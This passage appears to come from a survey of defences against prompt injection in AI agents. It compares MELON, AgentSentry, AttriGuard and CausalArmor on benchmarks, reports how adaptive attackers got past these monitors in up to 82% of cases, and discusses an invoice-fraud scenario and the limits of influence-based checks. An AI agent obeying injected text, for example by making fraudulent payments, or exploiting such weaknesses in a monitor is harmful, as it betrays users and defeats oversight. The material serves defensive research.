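The invoice fraud could also get past AttriGuard, because the rewritten notice would still contain the new account number.

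### MELON and AgentSentry: taking the request away

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite change. In a masked run, it keeps the tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call evidently didn't depend on the user's request. Because the masked agent has no task of its own, it may carry out an injected instruction several steps earlier than the real agent does. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked runs and compares each real call with all of them. It compares only the tool calls because the two runs may word their replies differently.

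Zhu and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of raising an alarm whenever the masked run calls any tool, because many injections make the masked agent call a tool but don't divert the real agent from its task. Stopping those runs would interrupt harmless work.

On GPT-4o, a version of MELON that also reinforces the user's instructions let 0.32% of attacks succeed, while the agent completed 68.7% of its tasks under attack. Other groups measured lower task completion. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 45.1% for the same version of MELON on the same model, using a newer version of AgentDojo and a different mix of attacks. Each group tests rival methods in its own set-up, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

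AgentSentry varies both the request and the tool outputs. After each tool output arrives, it runs the next decision in four versions: with the user's request or a neutral prompt, and with the original tool outputs or cleaned ones. It records the proposed calls without executing them. Each proposal gets a severity score of 2 if it would send data or change something, 1 if it only reads data or drifts from the task, and 0 otherwise. The influence of the tool outputs is then

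$$\text{IE} = \text{severity}(\text{neutral prompt, original outputs}) - \text{severity}(\text{neutral prompt, cleaned outputs}).$$

In one test, a calendar entry contained an injected instruction to send an email. With the neutral prompt, the agent proposed sending the email when it saw the original entry but not when it saw the cleaned one, so the influence was 2. AgentSentry also tracks how the scores change across steps to catch attacks that take effect gradually. When it raises an alarm, it cleans the tool outputs, revises the action and lets the task continue.

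Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry with three models and three families of fixed attack. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed an average of 74.6% of their tasks under attack. With the reinforced version of MELON, they completed an average of 45.2%, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded. Much of the difference in task completion is probably because AgentSentry repairs the context and continues after an alarm, while MELON is mainly a detector. Without the comparison with cleaned outputs, 22.5% of attacks on a set of office tasks succeeded. AgentSentry needs at least four extra model calls after every tool output.

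Neither system is well suited to the invoice fraud, because the agent makes that transfer only when it has both the user's request and the documents. With a neutral prompt, the agent has no reason to pay anyone, so MELON would probably find no matching call. If the invoice did lead AgentSentry's test runs to propose a payment, they would probably propose it with both the original and the cleaned documents, so the measured influence would be zero.

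### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks overstates how safe it is, because a determined attacker will rewrite an injection until it works. For this reason, He and colleagues built an automated attacker that was given details of how each defence worked and which calls it had blocked. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases, against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

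| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| AttriGuard, strongest rewriting | 0% | 6.6% |

Three defences that had stopped all or nearly all the fixed attacks failed in 30% to 82% of the cases. AttriGuard failed in 4 of the 61 cases, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16% for its failure rate. Raising the limit to 500 attempts helped the attacker against the other three but not against AttriGuard. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, AttriGuard failed in 9.8% of cases.

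All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. A visit can look like a reasonable way to gather information, so the injected text only had to hint that more details were available there. Since the text contained no instruction to weaken, the agent still made the call in the replay.

The DoomArena attacker also adapted, but to the conversation and not to how the defence worked, so CausalArmor's 3.7% is not comparable with AttriGuard's 6.6%. The CausalArmor paper warns that an attacker who knew the proxy model could tune an attack against it, and advises companies to keep the model's identity secret or change the model regularly.

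### When a document is supposed to decide

A user may legitimately ask an agent to act on what a document says. For example, a user might tell an agent to send money to Alice and let it look up her account number in a document. The number then strongly influences the transfer, but the user still chose Alice as the recipient. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence scores can't distinguish this from an attack, because they measure what shaped an action, not whether the user authorised it.

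They tested the argument on 24 constructed cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending email, adding someone to a meeting and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case had two versions. In one, the user's request contained a detail that the action needed, and in the other, a legitimate tool supplied it. The action, its effect and the user's permission were the same in both versions. CausalArmor's code was not available, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. The score is the support from the user's request minus the support from tool outputs, and a lower score makes the action look more like an attack.

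Moving the detail from the request to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 and 1.01 with Gemma 3. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice, lowered the score by an average of only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. On average, the harmless change of source therefore moved the score about twice as far as the loss of authorisation. This was true of 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma.

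The same pattern appeared in benchmark tasks without attacks. The user's request outweighed the tool outputs in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary detail, and in 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. The sample of 29 decisions shows that the problem occurs, but it is too small to estimate how often.

Ahad and colleagues also measured how often such scores lead to a wrong decision. They tested two complete defences, AttriGuard and AgentWatcher, on the 24 cases. AgentWatcher applies written rules to the most influential text.

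| Check | Authorised actions flagged or blocked | Unauthorised actions flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor's score at its default margin, Llama | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| CausalArmor's score at its default margin, Gemma | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Same score, margin with no false alarms, Llama | 0% | 25.0% |
| Same score, margin with no false alarms, Gemma | 0% | 37.5% |
| AgentWatcher, when outside text agrees with the user | 16.7% | 87.5% |
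| AgentWatcher, when outside text conflicts with the user | 100% | 100% |
| AttriGuard | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No margin cleanly separated the two kinds of action. AgentWatcher separated them fairly well, but it flagged everything when the outside text contradicted the user.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AttriGuard's two block rates runs from 36 points lower for unauthorised actions to 15 points higher. The result doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks unauthorised actions less often than authorised ones, but there is no evidence that it blocks them more often either. The tolerant match partly explains this. When AttriGuard's language model judged a call, it blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones. But AttriGuard automatically allowed 57.5% of the unauthorised calls because the replay had produced an identical call, compared with 29.2% of the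 authorised calls.

AttriGuard looked better in complete runs. On 14 tasks with text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defence and 2.9% with it. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would do most damage to the user's goals in these runs, but the data did not support this. An agent can recover after a block, and in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard stopped the unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But in all nine runs where it stopped an authorised action, the agent failed to achieve the user's goal.

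The runs also exposed a bug in the tested version of AttriGuard. After blocking a call, it could skip the check on the agent's next call, which left 18 of 168 privileged calls unchecked. The researchers reported the bug, and a small code fix restored the check.

### How far the defences can answer the objection

The 24 cases are constructed examples, chosen because the same detail could come from either source, so the table's error rates don't predict those of a working agent. A false alarm also does less harm in CausalArmor than readers may assume from the table, because the system cleans the documents instead of blocking the call. A legitimate account number should remain after the cleaning, as the rent increase did in the landlord's notice.

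False alarms still slow the agent down. In the rebuilt version of CausalArmor, 18 of 26 harmless decisions triggered cleaning, which took 2.4 seconds on average. This may explain much of the delay in CausalArmor's own tests, where harmless tasks took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long even though scoring adds only about 10% to the time of a call.

He and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They exclude cases of *pure explicit delegation*, in which the user lets an action depend entirely on a document that an attacker can alter. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, for example, an attacker only has to add an item to the list. Excluding these cases and attacks that produce only text removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attacks. Even if every excluded attack had succeeded, AttriGuard's overall failure rate on fixed attacks would have been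 no more than 6.6%.

The exclusion is narrow. Suppose a user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. The page can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but an attack that makes the agent write to Carol still counts as a failure of the defence. He and colleagues argue that when a user delegates fully, the attribution is correct and the problem is the document's authenticity, which no measure of influence can establish.

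The payment agent has this difficulty, so no threshold on influence could let through a genuine notice of new bank details and stop a forged one. Ahad and colleagues conclude that a defence should check authority separately. This company could do so by restricting the payment tool to the stored account until an employee has confirmed the new one with the supplier by telephone.
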